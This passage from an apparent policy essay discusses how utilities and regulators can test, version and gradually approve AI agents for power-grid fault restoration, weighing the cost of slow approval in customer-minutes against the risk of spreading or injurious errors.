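Collecting 299 new results in shadow operation takes about nine months, so if the vendor withdraws the old model after six months, the utility has no approved version left. Before relying on the agent, the utility should therefore secure access to each version for several years, by contract or by keeping a copy on its own computers. The drawback of keeping an old model is that newer ones may be more capable or harder to deceive.

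Smaller changes need less testing. If the vendor changes how the agent reads weather data, engineers can repeat the cases in which weather matters and check a sample of the rest. If the agent learns from experience, Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change it makes to itself as a repair with its own version number. The utility in this example avoids the problem by clearing the agent's memory after each fault, giving up some possible improvement so that its evidence stays valid.

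When a new solar plant or a rebuilt line changes one feeder, the utility should return the AI to an advisory role on that feeder until engineers have checked the guard's limits and the simulator's model. The other feeders can operate as before.

### The cost of slow approval

Caution harms customers, who stay without power for longer while the utility collects evidence. The F-16's automatic ground avoidance system shows how long such delays can last. Researchers began work on it in the 1980s, about three decades before it entered service. The Air Force attributed about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to collisions with the ground. Part of the delay was technical, since early aircraft lacked good terrain maps and fast computers, but faster approval would probably have saved some pilots.

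A utility can estimate how much delaying the agent would add to interruptions on its own network. At the savings per operation in the Department of Energy's review, conventional automation would avoid about 27 million customer-minutes of interruption a year for a utility with 400 faults. The utility can get most of this benefit without AI, so a delay forgoes only the agent's additional improvement. If the agent would improve on conventional automation by 10%, each year of delay would mean about 2.7 million more customer-minutes of interruption.

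Suppose a typical error by the agent cuts off 2,000 extra customers for two hours, which adds 240,000 customer-minutes of lost supply. The agent would have to make about 11 such errors a year to cancel its benefit. An agent that harmed customers on 1% of faults would make only four a year. On this measure the objection is right, and a long trial would do more harm than good.

The result reverses if an error can spread. A five-hour blackout affecting a million customers amounts to 300 million lost customer-minutes. An added 0.9% chance per year of the agent causing one, or about once in 110 years, would cancel the whole benefit. No trial of reasonable length could rule out such a small chance. Customer-minutes also leave out injuries, and an agent that energises a line under repair could kill someone.

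Approval should take longest where errors can spread or injure people. If engineers can show that the worst permitted command affects 500 customers and that separate equipment protects the crews, a regulator could allow the agent to take limited action after a few months. Regulators should require much more evidence before letting it control lines that connect whole districts, however well it has done on small feeders. The NERC standard's exemption for limited-impact schemes and Idaho National Laboratory's levels of consequence both follow this principle.

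Starting with AI that only advises operators also means customers lose less while automation is delayed. The Department of Energy's rough comparison of operator-approved and automatic switching suggests that, at least outside storms, customers get most of the benefit of automation even when a person approves each plan.

Regulators can cause delays that produce no evidence, such as when a file waits a year for a reviewer. NERC's four-month review period is a useful model if the coordinator has enough qualified staff to meet it.

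Stewart and colleagues include a chapter on the consequences of not deploying AI, and they don't expect standards and regulation to keep up with its adoption. They also worry about small utilities, which often face less regulation, can't afford to test several products, and have little power to make vendors change their products. If a strict process covered only large utilities, the least-tested agents could end up at the companies that are least able to supervise them. Small utilities could share the cost of a common test set and an independent review, and then test only what differs on their own feeders.

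Pendleton and colleagues, who address their recommendations to federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations, argue that the current momentum behind AI is strong enough to support the extra cost of resilience. Utilities could apply this to contracts they sign now by requiring access to logs, fixed model versions and a way to disconnect the agent. These terms would be harder to add later, because a utility that already depends on an agent has little leverage over its vendor.

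A regulator could also grant limited authority early, with an expiry date. Customers would benefit sooner, and the permission would lapse if the utility stopped collecting evidence. The utility would have to keep its fallback ready for that date, because otherwise letting the permission expire would put the power supply at risk.
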